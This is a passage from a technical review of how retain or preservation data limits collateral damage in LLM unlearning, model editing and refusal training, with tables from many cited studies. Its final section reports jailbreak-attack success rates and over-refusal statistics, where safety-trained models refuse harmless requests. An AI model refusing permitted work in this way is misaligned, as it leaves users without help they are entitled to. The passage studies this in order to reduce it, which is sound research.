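More training usually increases both forgetting and damage, so to compare the methods fairly, Chang and Lee adjusted the learning rate and the length of training until a forgetting score, which started at 0.30, was between 0.65 and 0.75. They scored the neighbour sets from 0 to 1 by averaging four measures: word overlap with the correct answer, similarity to the old output, the probability of the correct answer, and whether the new answer agreed factually with the correct one.

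With no preservation data, scores fell most on the similarly worded questions under all four methods. Gradient ascent cut the score on these questions by 51%, against 42% for entity neighbours and 43% for domain neighbours. NPO's results were almost the same. IDK and DPO did more damage to every set, and the similarly worded questions lost between 3.5 and 12.5 points more than the others.

### Three retain sets, three test sets

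Chang and Lee then used each neighbour set in turn as the retain set, once with ordinary loss and once with a KL penalty, and tested the model on all three sets. Averaging their scores over the four unlearning methods gives the following drops, as percentages of the score before unlearning.

| Retain set | Loss on entity neighbours | Loss on domain neighbours | Loss on similarly worded questions |
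|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.3 | 57.4 | 65.8 |
| Domain, ordinary loss | 57.3 | 55.1 | 61.9 |
| Entity, ordinary loss | 50.2 | 50.1 | 61.0 |
| Similarly worded, ordinary loss | 53.7 | 50.2 | 46.8 |
| Domain, KL penalty | 59.4 | 62.1 | 63.9 |
| Entity, KL penalty | 59.6 | 62.0 | 67.4 |
| Similarly worded, KL penalty | 53.8 | 53.7 | 58.3 |

Training on similarly worded questions preserved performance on such questions better than the other two retain sets did, by an average of 14.7 points with ordinary loss and 7.35 points with the KL penalty. It also worked well for the other groups. The only clear exception was entity neighbours under ordinary loss, which were better preserved by training on entity neighbours.

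Surprisingly, domain neighbours lost more when the KL penalty used domain data (62.1%) than when there was no penalty (57.4%). Entity data didn't help entity neighbours either. This may be because the runs were compared at the same forgetting score. A penalty resists every change to the model, so training may have to push harder to reach that score, which may do more damage than the penalty prevents.

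In the three-weight model, protecting one skill moved the damage to the others. The ordinary-loss results show little sign of this, since every unprotected group lost less than it did without a retain set. The KL penalty on entity data increased the loss on both other groups, by 4.6 and 1.6 points, but differences this small could easily come from the training settings.

Training settings affect the results enough to cast some doubt on the larger differences too. When Chang and Lee raised DPO's learning rate from 0.000006 to 0.000007, the loss on similarly worded questions rose from 58% to 70%, while the forgetting score rose only from 0.600 to 0.622. Under ordinary loss, the models trained on similarly worded questions also forgot slightly less, with an average score of 0.675 compared with 0.694 for domain data, which could account for part of their 14.7-point advantage. That advantage was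 largest under gradient ascent and reversed under NPO, where domain data protected the similarly worded questions better. The paper doesn't describe separate training and test questions within each neighbour set, so some of the benefit may come from training on the test questions.

Chang and Lee also ran the first comparison, without preservation data, on TOFU, a benchmark of questions about invented authors. A model learns about these authors through extra training, so researchers know exactly what it has been taught. Chang and Lee write that similarly worded questions again lost the most, but the scores in their appendix don't support this. Under gradient ascent, domain neighbours lost 42% and similarly worded questions 35%. Domain neighbours also lost more under IDK and DPO, and the two groups were level under NPO. Each group had only 34 questions. Therefore, only the experiment with real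 people supports the finding about wording.

### Wording, or the kind of fact?

Questions with the same wording usually ask for the same kind of fact. For example, "When was X born?" always asks for a date of birth. If unlearning damages a model's answers to such questions, the damage might depend on either the wording or the kind of fact.

Chang and Lee had GPT-4o write three paraphrases of each question and kept the questions for which the original model could answer all three. If phrasing alone caused the damage, rewording should have removed the difference between questions originally worded like the forget set and the other questions, but it only reduced it. Under gradient ascent, the paraphrased questions in the first group lost 56% and those in the second lost 49%. The two groups had almost the same score after unlearning, 0.310 and 0.313, so the difference comes from the first group's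 higher starting score. Chang and Lee accept that meaning plays a part as well as wording.

The evaluation also included similarly worded questions about companies, creative works, fictional characters and products. Every target was a person, so if similarity of subject were the main cause of damage, scores on questions about people should have fallen most. Under gradient ascent they fell 51%, while scores in the other categories fell between 79% and 84%. That is evidence against this explanation, although the other categories started from lower scores, and the model's knowledge of them may have been less secure. The published figures for gradient ascent and NPO are identical in all four of those categories, which suggests a copying error.

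The gradient analysis is weaker evidence. Chang and Lee ran gradient ascent on one group of similarly worded questions and measured the size of the model's weight gradients on other questions. The gradients grew faster on questions worded like that group than on questions worded differently. But the first-order theory predicts damage from the inner product of two gradients, and their size doesn't show whether they point the same way. Gradients also tend to grow on a question once the model has begun to get it wrong, so the growth may result from the damage.

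Bushipaka and colleagues (2025), in *Standard vs. Modular Sampling*, adopt the similarly worded neighbour set and link the effect to the unlearning task's question-and-answer format. This resembles Yao and colleagues' decision to match the format of their retain set to that of the forget set.

*Rethinking Benign Relearning* examines how forgotten information returns when someone later fine-tunes the model on harmless data. Data worded like the forgotten content triggered the recovery even when it was on a different topic, because its gradients and internal representations aligned with those of the forgotten content. A retain set of questions worded this way might therefore protect its neighbours but also weaken the forgetting. The slightly lower forgetting scores in Chang and Lee's ordinary-loss experiment fit this, but the difference is too small to establish it.

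Chang and Lee studied only facts about named people and things, in models with seven and eight billion parameters. They did not test hazardous knowledge, where the forget set may be a collection of research papers with no question template to match.

### Close neighbours or Wikipedia text?

Li, Pan and colleagues used WikiText as the retain set when unlearning hazardous knowledge with RMU, and kept related subjects for testing. After unlearning bioweapons material, for example, they tested general biology, as Chang and Lee note. Ko and colleagues later found knowledge holes in RMU models, so keeping the models stable on Wikipedia text had not preserved their answers to every harmless question. In a newer WMDP experiment, *RA$^2$* (2026) found that cutting the WikiText examples from 500 to 25 barely changed the MMLU score, but the experiment varied the amount of retain data, not its subject.

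*Opt-Out* (2024), which studied how to make models forget specific people, argued that a general retain set might not separate knowledge of a person from related information. It instead built a retain set for each target from ten closely linked people, selecting those with popular Wikipedia pages.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of choice in *From Anchors to Supervision*. Given only a person's name, their system repeatedly asks the model what it associates with that person. It records the answers as a graph of linked names and events, then writes forget questions about the target and retain questions about the target's neighbours in the graph. When the target is Taylor Swift, the answer to one retain question is Ed Sheeran.

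The researchers kept the forget questions and replaced the neighbour questions with Wikipedia data. They tested Llama-2-7b-chat on questions about real public figures, scoring the overlap between its answers and the correct ones from 0 to 1. Before unlearning, the model scored 0.690 on neighbouring facts and 0.678 on the facts it was supposed to forget.

| Method | Retain data | Score on forgotten facts | Score on neighbouring facts |
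|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent with ordinary loss | Wikipedia | 0.483 | 0.564 |
| Gradient ascent with ordinary loss | Neighbour questions | 0.486 | 0.584 |
| Gradient ascent with a KL penalty | Wikipedia | 0.535 | 0.603 |
| Gradient ascent with a KL penalty | Neighbour questions | 0.541 | 0.616 |

Neighbour questions reduced the damage to neighbouring facts by about 15% with either loss. This is only weak evidence that close neighbours protect better than Wikipedia data, because the models also retained slightly more of what they were supposed to forget and the results have no error bars. The benefit is also small.

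The same researchers' results for gradient ascent alone are less encouraging. With no retain data, the model scored 0.537 on the forgotten facts and 0.638 on their neighbours. It forgot slightly more than the KL version with neighbour questions, yet lost less of the neighbouring knowledge. The two runs used different learning rates and training lengths, so this doesn't show that the KL penalty caused harm. But changing those settings can evidently matter as much as changing the retain data.

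### Facts that belong to both sets

In these experiments, the facts to forget and the facts to retain were separate, but in real documents they overlap. For example, a newspaper may demand the removal of an article about an earthquake that Wikipedia also describes. The model should then forget the article but retain its knowledge of the earthquake.

Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark called DUSK to study this. They invented 120 professors and wrote five documents about them in different styles, including an interview and a career timeline. Sixty professors appear in all five documents, and each document has 12 more professors of its own. The researchers trained a Llama-3-8B model on all five documents and then had it unlearn one, leaving four retained documents that still stated every shared fact. For comparison, they trained another model on those four alone.

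They tested nine unlearning set-ups and stopped each after the first epoch in which its score on retain-only facts fell below 70 out of 100. The scores measure word overlap with the correct answers. Some of the results are below.

| Model | Facts only in the forgotten document | Shared facts | Facts only in retained documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 83.8 | 98.6 | 88.7 |
| Trained without the forgotten document | 5.2 | 98.3 | 84.8 |
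| Gradient ascent | 24.3 | 50.7 | 52.5 |
| Gradient ascent with ordinary loss | 38.2 | 63.7 | 63.6 |
| Gradient ascent with a KL penalty | 24.9 | 56.2 | 57.4 |
| RMU | 55.1 | 74.0 | 64.0 |

The model trained without the forgotten document kept almost all the shared facts, so removing that document did not require losing them. Yet gradient ascent reduced the score on shared facts by 48% relative to that model, compared with 38% for retain-only facts. The proportional loss was larger for shared facts in eight of the nine set-ups. Under RMU the two losses were about equal.

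This follows from the training objective. The forgotten document states the shared facts, so the forgetting loss directly weakens them, while the retain loss counteracts this. The forgetting loss harms retain-only facts only through features they share with the document. A fact in the retain set can therefore still be lost if the forget set also contains it.

Gradient ascent alone and gradient ascent with a KL penalty are a useful comparison because they forgot almost equally. Adding the penalty raised scores by 5.5 points on shared facts and 4.9 on retain-only facts, but both scores were still about 30 points or more below those of the model trained without the document. The other pairs are harder to interpret because the stopping rule did not equalize forgetting in those pairs. NPO alone retained more shared facts than NPO with ordinary loss, 73.4 against 54.4, but it also retained much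 more of the document it was supposed to forget.

### When protecting neighbours gets in the way

Li, Pan and colleagues worried that a retain set close to the forget set would undo the forgetting. Cheng and colleagues found a milder version of this problem in an image classifier. Swapping the retain set also had a much bigger effect there than in any of the language-model experiments.

The classifier sorted photographs from CIFAR-100 into 20 broad groups, one of which was fish. The goal was to make it stop recognizing aquarium fish as fish. The other four kinds of fish were treated as close neighbours, and the remaining 95 classes as distant. The first stage of the method increased the loss on aquarium fish while holding the loss on retained images at its original value. One version did this for distant images only, and the other for all retained images, including the neighbours.

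| Protected images | Aquarium fish, training images | Other fish, training images | Other fish, unseen images | Distant classes, training images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distant classes only | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 100.00 |
| Distant classes and other fish | 7.13 | 98.30 | 72.75 | 99.99 |

The figures are classification accuracies in percent. They follow Cheng and colleagues' text because the row labels in their table appear to be reversed.

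When the retain set contained only distant images, the classifier stopped recognizing fish altogether. This was presumably the simplest solution, because all the fish share one label and the network can reject aquarium fish by rejecting everything that looks like a fish, without misclassifying any of the retain images. Accuracy on the distant training images stayed at 100%, so a test on those alone would have found no damage.

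Adding the other fish to the retain set preserved recognition of nearly all of them, but the model also recognized 7% of the aquarium fish. Cheng and colleagues wanted complete forgetting, so they considered this a failure. They preferred to let recognition of the other fish collapse in a first stage and restore it in a second, using updates designed to keep the aquarium fish forgotten. The resulting model scored 78.2% on unseen images of other fish, compared with 80.0% for the original classifier, and recognized no aquarium fish in the training images.

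A developer removing dangerous knowledge might reject a 7% failure rate that would be acceptable when removing a nuisance. The experiment doesn't show that the conflict is equally severe in language models, because every fish in this classifier had the same label, while two facts about virology can have different answers.

### Could the forget set be doing the harm?

All of this assumes that the model has learned what is in the forget set. But someone who asks a company to delete their personal details can't see which ones the model learned, and may list many it didn't. *Confess What You Know* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) argues that such requests are a major source of damage.

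The experiment used TOFU's invented authors so that the researchers could control what the model had learned. For each of 20 target authors, they selected five questions the model had learned and five it had never seen. They ran gradient ascent without a retain set, first to unlearn the known questions alone and then to unlearn both kinds together.

Since the two groups were the same size, each contributed half of the average forgetting gradient. If $g_K$ is the gradient on the known questions, $g_U$ the gradient on the unknown ones and $g_R$ the gradient on retained questions, one training step increases the retained loss by approximately

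$$\Delta \mathcal{L}_R \approx \frac{\eta}{2}\langle g_K, g_R\rangle + \frac{\eta}{2}\langle g_U, g_R\rangle.$$

The second term was much larger throughout training. Kim and colleagues explain that the gradient on an unknown question doesn't target a stored fact, so it overlaps broadly with what the model uses for other questions. The linear example in the previous section suggests another reason, which is that the first gradient-ascent step is much larger for an unknown answer than for a learned one, because the learned answer starts with a small error.

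The unknown questions dominated the calculated gradients in the mixed run, but the damage measured after 60 steps was less one-sided, and known questions alone could also do substantial damage. The model's average probability for the correct answers to retained questions fell from 0.995 to 0.658 after training on known questions alone, and to 0.412 when the request included unknown ones. The targeted facts were forgotten about equally in both runs. The difference in damage was slight when measured by word overlap, at 0.640 against 0.609.

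Kim and colleagues then compared ways of building a forget set without access to the training data. Their method prompts the model for facts about a person and discards claims the model doesn't repeat consistently. About 54% of the resulting questions concerned things the model had never learned. The share was 91% with a simpler method that prompted a pretrained model to recall facts freely. The loss on retained questions rose by 0.11 with the first forget set and by 3.53 with the second. The two sets also differed in other ways, so the difference in share may not explain the entire gap in loss.

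Retain data reduced these differences. Under gradient ascent alone, the probability of correct answers to retained questions ranged from 0.33 to 0.62 across the benchmark's own forget set and three substitutes constructed in different ways. When the researchers added ordinary loss on a retain set, the range was 0.76 to 0.84. The models also forgot less in most cases. With the benchmark's own forget set, the probability of the answers they were meant to forget was 0.303 without retain data and 0.448 with it.

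The benefit did not extend reliably to other subjects. With the same forget set, adding retain data greatly improved the word-overlap score on invented authors but lowered the score on general world facts from 0.907 to 0.854. With two of the constructed forget sets, however, it raised the score on world facts, so its effect on more distant knowledge depended on the forget set.

Even a forget set that the model knows well contains material that doesn't need to be removed. Koh, Baek and colleagues point out in *Forget What Matters, Keep the Rest* that applying the forgetting loss equally to every token can cause unnecessary damage, because words such as "the" carry little of the information to be removed. Training on the retain set may then have to repair damage that a more selective forgetting loss would have avoided.

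Chang and Lee kept the forget set fixed and included only questions the model had answered correctly, so the forget set can't explain why their results changed with the retain set. It could matter more for RMU, because the research papers used as its biology forget set are full of details that a small model may never have learned. Scrambling the model's activations on those passages could damage its general knowledge of biology without removing anything dangerous. Kim and colleagues tested other unlearning methods on data about invented and real people, so whether the same thing happens with RMU is still unknown.

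## What do model editors damage when Wikipedia stands in for everything the model knows?

When researchers replace the retain set in an unlearning experiment, other things usually change too. Chang and Lee had to adjust the learning rate and training length for each comparison, and those settings also affected the damage. Model editing avoids much of this difficulty because editors such as MEMIT and AlphaEdit calculate the weight change with a formula, which the preservation data enters through a single matrix. Researchers can replace only that matrix and see which abilities get worse.

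Developers mostly use model editing to correct facts, not to make models safer. But the usual preservation data for editing is Wikipedia text, as it was for RMU, so editing experiments are a good test of what a Wikipedia sample protects.

### From a new fact to a weight change

Suppose we want a model to say that Spotify is headquartered in Oslo instead of Stockholm. MEMIT and AlphaEdit treat a weight matrix $W$ in one of the model's layers as a lookup table. The input to the matrix is a vector $k$, the key, which represents the subject of the prompt. The output $Wk$, the value, carries what the model has stored about that subject.

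The editor runs the prompt through the model and records the key $k$ at the last token of "Spotify". It then uses gradient descent, typically for 25 steps, to find a value $v$ that would make the model answer "Oslo". Finally, it must find a weight change $\Delta$ that moves the output for this key from $Wk$ to $v$.

Many different changes would do that. Both methods choose among them using the preservation covariance $C = \mathbb{E}[k k^{\top}]$, averaged over keys from ordinary text. Its diagonal entries measure how strongly the text uses each coordinate of the key, and the off-diagonal entries show which coordinates are active together.

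MEMIT adds $\lambda C$ to its formula as a penalty. For GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters, Meng and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 15,000, which gives preservation the weight of 15,000 average keys. That weight stays the same however many facts the editor adds at once, so preservation has relatively less influence in a larger batch of edits.

If the edit changes a single fact and must fit it exactly, the output for any other key $q$ changes by

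$$\Delta q = (v - Wk)\,\frac{q^{\top} C^{-1} k}{k^{\top} C^{-1} k}.$$

This is the inner product from the linear model with $C^{-1}$ inserted in the middle. The inverse is large in directions the preservation text rarely uses, so the formula puts most of the edit there.

In a simple example, keys have three coordinates. Encyclopedic text uses the first, computer code uses the second, and hardly anything uses the third. The edit's key is $(1,1,1)$. If $C$ comes from Wikipedia, its diagonal might be $(1, 0.01, 0.01)$, with zeros elsewhere. The edit then changes the output for an encyclopedic key $(1,0,0)$ by 0.5% of the change it makes to the target, but it changes the output for a code key $(0,1,0)$ by 50%. If we add code to the sample so that the diagonal becomes $(1, 1, 0.01)$, both change by about 1%, which is much less damage to code and slightly more to encyclopedic text.

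AlphaEdit instead blocks the directions that the preservation text uses most. With the filter $P$ built from $C$, Fang and colleagues choose the edit that minimises

$$\|(W+\Delta P)K_1 - V_1\|^2 + \|\Delta P\|^2,$$

where $K_1$ and $V_1$ hold the new keys and values. For a series of edits they add $\|\Delta P K_p\|^2$, which protects the keys $K_p$ of earlier edits. The term $\|\Delta P\|^2$ only limits the size of the edit.

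In the example, a Wikipedia sample would keep the edit from using the first coordinate but leave it free to use the code coordinate. The choice of sample also affects every later edit, because the method computes its null space only once, as *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (2026) points out.

*Moir* (Kwon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) shows that preservation data affects these updates only through $C$. It proves that also weighting each output direction by its effect on the model's loss doesn't change the edit when the edit must fit the new facts exactly, because the weighting cancels out. MEMIT fits them only approximately, so it matches the theorem only in a limit, but its formula also depends on the preservation text only through $C$. Two collections of text with the same $C$ would therefore produce the same edit, even if they had no sentence in common. If Wikipedia hardly uses the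 directions that code depends on, a larger sample of Wikipedia won't help protect them.

### Replacing Wikipedia in OLMo-2

To test this, Kwon and colleagues used OLMo-2-7B-Instruct, a model whose pretraining data is public. They used MEMIT to make 2,000 edits at once from CounterFact, a collection of deliberately false facts, and varied only the text used to compute $C$. The usual version used 100,000 Wikipedia articles. Another used the model's own pretraining mix, which is 95.4% web pages, 2.1% code, 2.1% scientific papers, 0.6% mathematics and only 0.1% Wikipedia.

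They tested the edited models on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, and HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. The table also includes a second Wikipedia sample, from a collection called Dolma, and text the model wrote itself. All figures are percentages.

| Text behind $C$ | Edits recalled when paraphrased | Neighbouring facts | MMLU | Maths | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | – | – | 59.2 | 77.3 | 39.0 |
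| Wikipedia | 44.3 | 48.1 | 52.7 | 35.2 | 14.0 |
| Wikipedia, from Dolma | 38.3 | 46.2 | 55.0 | 37.8 | 23.2 |
| Pretraining mix | 38.6 | 45.5 | 55.2 | 48.5 | 23.8 |
| Model's own text | 38.6 | 42.9 | 54.8 | 48.3 | 26.8 |

With Wikipedia, the model lost over half its maths score and almost two-thirds of its code score, but only about a tenth of its MMLU score. Using the pretraining mix instead changed one matrix and recovered roughly a third of the maths loss and two-fifths of the code loss. After 5,000 edits, maths and code scores were close to zero whichever matrix was used.

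The Dolma sample is also encyclopedic text, yet it raised the code score almost as much as the pretraining mix did, and the two models differed by only one programming problem. Kwon and colleagues take the damage that remained with this sample as confirmation that encyclopedic text in general is the cause, but their code result is evidence against this.

Weaker editing may explain part of the reduced damage, since the model recalled fewer paraphrased edits with either replacement than with the usual Wikipedia sample. Sample size could also matter. The usual sample contained about 54.8 million tokens, while Kwon and colleagues drew only 100,000 from each part of the pretraining mix. They don't give the size of the Dolma sample.

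Comparing Dolma's Wikipedia with the pretraining mix is the fairest test of content, because the model recalled paraphrased edits about equally well with both. The maths score was 10.7 points higher with the mix, while the code score was only 0.6 points higher. This experiment therefore supports the claim that Wikipedia fails to represent what the model needs for maths, but gives little reason to believe the same about code.

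### Letting the model write its own preservation data

Most developers of open models don't publish their training data, so an editor usually can't sample from it. Kwon and colleagues' method, Moir, has the model generate a substitute. It picks one token at random from the model's vocabulary, lets the model continue for up to 256 tokens, and repeats this 100,000 times. It then calculates $C$ from all the resulting text, without filtering out nonsense. The process takes about two hours.

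The random token is meant to stop the model from defaulting to assistant replies. When Kwon and colleagues started OLMo-2 with only the marker that begins a document, more than half of its texts opened with the marker for an assistant's reply, and many went on to solve a maths problem or refuse a request. With a random first token, the model produced code, quiz questions, French prose and sports reports. Adding three more random tokens made preservation worse, perhaps because the model had to continue from gibberish.

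Kwon and colleagues argue that a model's own text is better preservation data than its pretraining data because later training has changed how the model works. As evidence, they show that the model predicts its own text about as well as the examples used in that later training. But texts on different subjects can be equally predictable, so this doesn't show that the model's own text and those examples use the same directions inside the model. On OLMo-2, the model's own text and pretraining data also preserved maths almost equally.

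The choice of text made a much larger difference in Qwen3-8B, which scored 88.2% on GSM8K before editing. After AlphaEdit made 20,000 edits in one batch, the model scored 79.9% when $C$ was computed from its own text and 10.9% when $C$ was computed from Wikipedia.

However, many of those edits failed. With Wikipedia, the edited model correctly predicted 38.8% of the tokens in the new answers. After 10,000 edits, accuracy was 62.0% with Wikipedia and 47.4% with the model's own text, so some of the protection could again come from weaker editing.

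The amount of new information the model absorbed can't account for most of the difference. Multiplying the number of edits by the share of correct tokens gives a rough measure of that amount. By this measure, the model absorbed slightly more from 10,000 edits with its own text as preservation data than from 5,000 edits with Wikipedia, yet its maths score was 75.9% in the first case and 12.4% in the second.

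Kwon and colleagues also applied AlphaEdit sequentially, so that each edit changed the weights before the next one began. These are the results after 5,000 edits, again as percentages.

| Model | Text behind $C$ | Answer tokens correct | Neighbouring facts | Maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 | Wikipedia | 72.5 | 60.5 | 73.9 |
| OLMo-2 | Its own | 85.2 | 45.1 | 75.6 |
| Llama-3.1 | Wikipedia | 82.9 | 53.6 | 66.4 |
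| Llama-3.1 | Its own | 78.4 | 43.3 | 68.9 |
| Qwen3 | Wikipedia | 81.4 | 57.3 | 0.2 |
| Qwen3 | Its own | 85.3 | 36.9 | 56.5 |

Qwen3 learned the new facts better when the preservation matrix came from its own text rather than Wikipedia, and it still kept far more of its maths ability. This is the paper's strongest evidence that the choice of preservation data matters. But the other two models kept most of their maths ability with either matrix, so using Wikipedia isn't always disastrous.

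Neighbouring facts scored lower with self-generated text in all three models. Kwon and colleagues write that their method extends protection to new abilities without redistributing it, but these scores suggest that some damage moved from maths to facts resembling the edits. Stronger editing might explain this in OLMo-2 and Qwen3, but in Llama-3.1 the edits were weaker and the neighbouring facts still lost ten points. The three-coordinate example predicts this loss when a sample gives less weight to encyclopedic text.

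Self-generated text has a similar weakness on uncommon subjects. If a model rarely writes about viruses unprompted, the directions it needs for virology would get little weight. Kwon and colleagues acknowledge that their method could under-sample rare abilities in models whose output has become very uniform.

### Could the editor itself be at fault?

The explanation so far assumes that the editors protect their preservation sample properly and do damage elsewhere. Liu, Liu and Li (2026), in *BetaEdit*, show that AlphaEdit doesn't fully protect even the sample. Because its filter treats small eigenvalues as zero, every edit disturbs the preserved outputs a little. The researchers call this knowledge leakage and, with the preserved keys in $K_0$, measure it as

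$$\|(W+\Delta)K_0 - WK_0\|_F.$$

Over 2,000 sequential edits to Llama-3-8B, AlphaEdit's leakage kept growing and often exceeded MEMIT's, although MEMIT only discourages such changes.

BetaEdit restores MEMIT's penalty inside AlphaEdit's filter. It also adds the keys of earlier edits to the protected set and recalculates the filter every 1,000 edits. After 5,000 CounterFact edits, Llama-3-8B scored 59.0 on MMLU with the full method and 10.0 without the leakage penalty. Under the paper's scoring, a model that answered every question with the same letter would score about 10.

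Coverage can't explain that collapse, because removing the penalty didn't change the preservation sample. Leakage probably contributed to Kwon and colleagues' results too. With $C$ computed from Wikipedia, Qwen3's MMLU score fell from 73.0% to 40.2% after 5,000 sequential edits, so even general knowledge was badly damaged. But leakage from a Wikipedia sample doesn't by itself explain why maths fell so much further, or why using different text helped preserve it. Liu, Liu and Li measured general ability only with MMLU, so we don't know whether BetaEdit would have preserved Qwen3's maths.

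Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) found in *FisherEdit* that AlphaEdit's filter, at its default setting on Llama-3-8B, blocks only a few dozen directions out of thousands. Turning it off hardly changed how well the model learned new facts, recognised paraphrases or kept neighbouring facts, but changing the strength of the size limit $\|\Delta P\|^2$ greatly affected all three. When they made the filter block more directions, the model kept neighbouring facts better, but many edits failed.

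If the size limit prevents nearly all the damage, the text used to compute $C$ should hardly matter. Kwon and colleagues' AlphaEdit results for maths on OLMo-2 and Llama-3.1 fit that, but on Qwen3, changing the text raised the maths score from almost nothing to 56.5%. The two studies used different models and settings. Yang and colleagues showed that the filter does little for facts that resemble the edits, but they didn't test maths or code with it switched off, so those few dozen directions may still matter for other abilities.

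Changing the text behind $C$ can change how many directions AlphaEdit blocks, as well as which ones. A better control would block the same number of directions with each kind of text, to separate the effect of the text's content from the effect of blocking more directions.

Yang and colleagues' method, FisherEdit, uses 1,000 MMLU questions as preservation data instead of Wikipedia. It estimates from them how sensitive the model's predictions are to each weight, and penalises changes to sensitive weights more heavily. Because it scores weights separately, Kwon and colleagues' theorem doesn't apply to it. Replacing the estimates with a uniform penalty lowered the score on neighbouring facts from 75.7% to 72.2%, so the data helped modestly. FisherEdit also kept programming performance stable after 1,000 edits, although its preservation data contained exam questions and not programming tasks.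 Some protection evidently extends to kinds of task outside the sample.

Liu, Si and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Covariance Trap*, question whether editors need $C$ at all. They studied edits to several facts about the same subject, such as a company's chief executive and its headquarters. Models often recalled the new facts when prompted with the original wording but failed when a user asked for them in an instruction. The researchers trace part of this failure to $C^{-1}$, which magnifies small differences between prompts in directions that are rare in the preservation text. The model could tolerate a shift of about 23.3 in the edited layer's output. Rewording a prompt shifted that output by 26.1 on average with the usual matrix, and by 17.4 when they replaced $C$ with the identity matrix, which treats all directions alike.

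This supports the account of where edits go, since $C^{-1}$ also steers them towards whatever Wikipedia leaves out. Liu, Si and colleagues go further and call $C$ redundant, because the keys of different subjects are already almost perpendicular. An edit to a fact about one company should therefore leave facts about another intact. Their full method, which uses the identity matrix, preserved unrelated facts nearly as well as the other editors. But perpendicular keys for two companies aren't evidence about the keys a model uses for arithmetic or Python. Liu, Si and colleagues didn't test those abilities, so an identity matrix might protect them better or worse than Wikipedia does.

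### What the locality test leaves out

Researchers were already checking edited models for collateral damage, mainly with a locality test. CounterFact pairs each edit with a neighbour set of related facts that should stay the same. For the Spotify edit, one such fact could be the location of another Swedish company's headquarters.

The test does detect damage to neighbouring facts. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) applied MEMIT edits to GPT-J one at a time and found that the score on these facts declined continuously. But the neighbouring facts are short factual statements like the edits, and Wikipedia, which supplies the preservation data, is full of such statements. A model could therefore lose the ability to work through a maths problem without any of its answers on the test changing.

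Fang and colleagues included some broader tests when they introduced AlphaEdit, but in the ones they highlighted, models judged the sentiment of a sentence, its grammar, or whether one sentence follows from another. These tasks require no calculation or programming. *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a wider range of tests, including competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions.

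The locality score can be misleading when used alone. Going by Kwon and colleagues' results after 5,000 sequential edits, a developer who picked the preservation data by that score would have chosen Wikipedia for all three models, including the one that could no longer do grade-school maths.

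## What does refusal training damage when its harmless examples are few or narrow?

Refusal training changes which requests a model will answer, whereas unlearning and editing change what it knows. Developers fine-tune the model on harmful requests paired with refusals. If the training set contained nothing else, the model could fit it by refusing every request, so developers add harmless requests paired with helpful answers. These harmless examples are the preservation data, and the model learns from them where refusal should stop.

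Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, write the usual objective as

$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha \sum_{(x,y)\in D_h} \ell(x,y;\theta) + (1-\alpha)\sum_{(x,y)\in D_b} \ell(x,y;\theta),$$

where $D_h$ holds the harmful requests and their refusals, $D_b$ the harmless requests and their answers, and $\ell$ is the ordinary training loss. With $\alpha = 1$, nothing holds the model's helpful behaviour in place. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) replaces the second term with a forward KL penalty on harmless prompts, and warns that the set of requests a model learns to refuse can still extend past the harmful ones.

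A small example shows why the choice of harmless requests should matter. Suppose a model's refusal score is a weighted sum of two features of a request, harmful intent and alarming wording, and both weights start at zero. Every harmful training example has both features, so its input is $(1,1)$. Training must raise its score to 2, and the smallest weight change that does this is $(1,1)$. A harmless question with alarming wording, such as how to kill a Python process, has the input $(0,1)$, so its score rises to 1.

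Adding recipes and holiday plans to the harmless set wouldn't help, because their input is $(0,0)$ and they score zero whatever the weights are. Adding the Python question would help, since holding its score at zero forces the weights to $(2,0)$. But these weights also make the model less likely to refuse some harmful requests. For example, a request that partly hides its intent behind a role-play might have the input $(0.5,1)$, and its score would fall from 1.5 to 1.

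### Training with and without harmless examples

In *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models*, Zhang, Loye and colleagues (2025) measured both effects in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. They combined 200 harmful questions with 20 jailbreak templates, which are reusable prompts meant to keep a model from refusing, and trained the model on 1,000 safe responses. Their preservation data was 100 harmless requests from XSTest, answered by the larger model DeepSeek-R1.

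To test safety, they asked the model 50 other harmful questions in three ways: plainly, with persuasive arguments, and through an automated attack that keeps rewriting the question. To test over-refusal, they used 150 XSTest requests they had left out of training. The ranges below cover three styles of reasoning in the training responses.

| Training data | Successful attacks | Harmless requests refused |
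|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 63.3% | 0.8% |
| Safe responses only | 1.3–2.0% | Up to 54.7% |
| Safe responses and 100 harmless examples | 4.0–7.3% | 6.7–12.0% |

The harmless examples made up only 9% of the training set, yet they prevented most of the over-refusal. However, the test requests came from the same collection as those examples, so the experiment shows only that harmless examples reduce over-refusal of similar requests. Their effect on other kinds of requests wasn't tested.

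In *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026) trained two Llama models on jailbreak prompts that had sometimes worked on those models, paired with the models' own safe responses. In a second run, they kept the same prompts in the same order but alternated them with harmless requests that looked like jailbreaks, such as long role-plays with innocent aims.

| Model | Training data | Successful attacks | Jailbreak-like harmless requests refused | Plain harmless requests refused |
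|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | None | 11.5% | 22.4% | 4.5% |
| Llama-3-8B | Harmful only | 2.1% | 83.8% | 32.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | Harmful and jailbreak-like harmless | 5.1% | 49.0% | 14.3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | None | 20.1% | 14.3% | 5.1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Harmful only | 1.1% | 90.0% | 55.1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Harmful and jailbreak-like harmless | 3.4% | 66.2% | 19.0% |

The added harmless examples all looked like jailbreaks, but they also cut refusals of plain harmless requests by more than half. The larger model still refused jailbreak-like harmless requests more than twice as often as before training, even though its training data included one for every harmful request.

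The harmful prompts caused most of the damage. When Gupta and colleagues trained the 8B model only on plain harmless requests, it refused 4.7% of plain requests and 32.4% of jailbreak-like ones. But they never mixed those plain requests with the harmful prompts, so we can't tell whether jailbreak-like examples protect better than plain ones.

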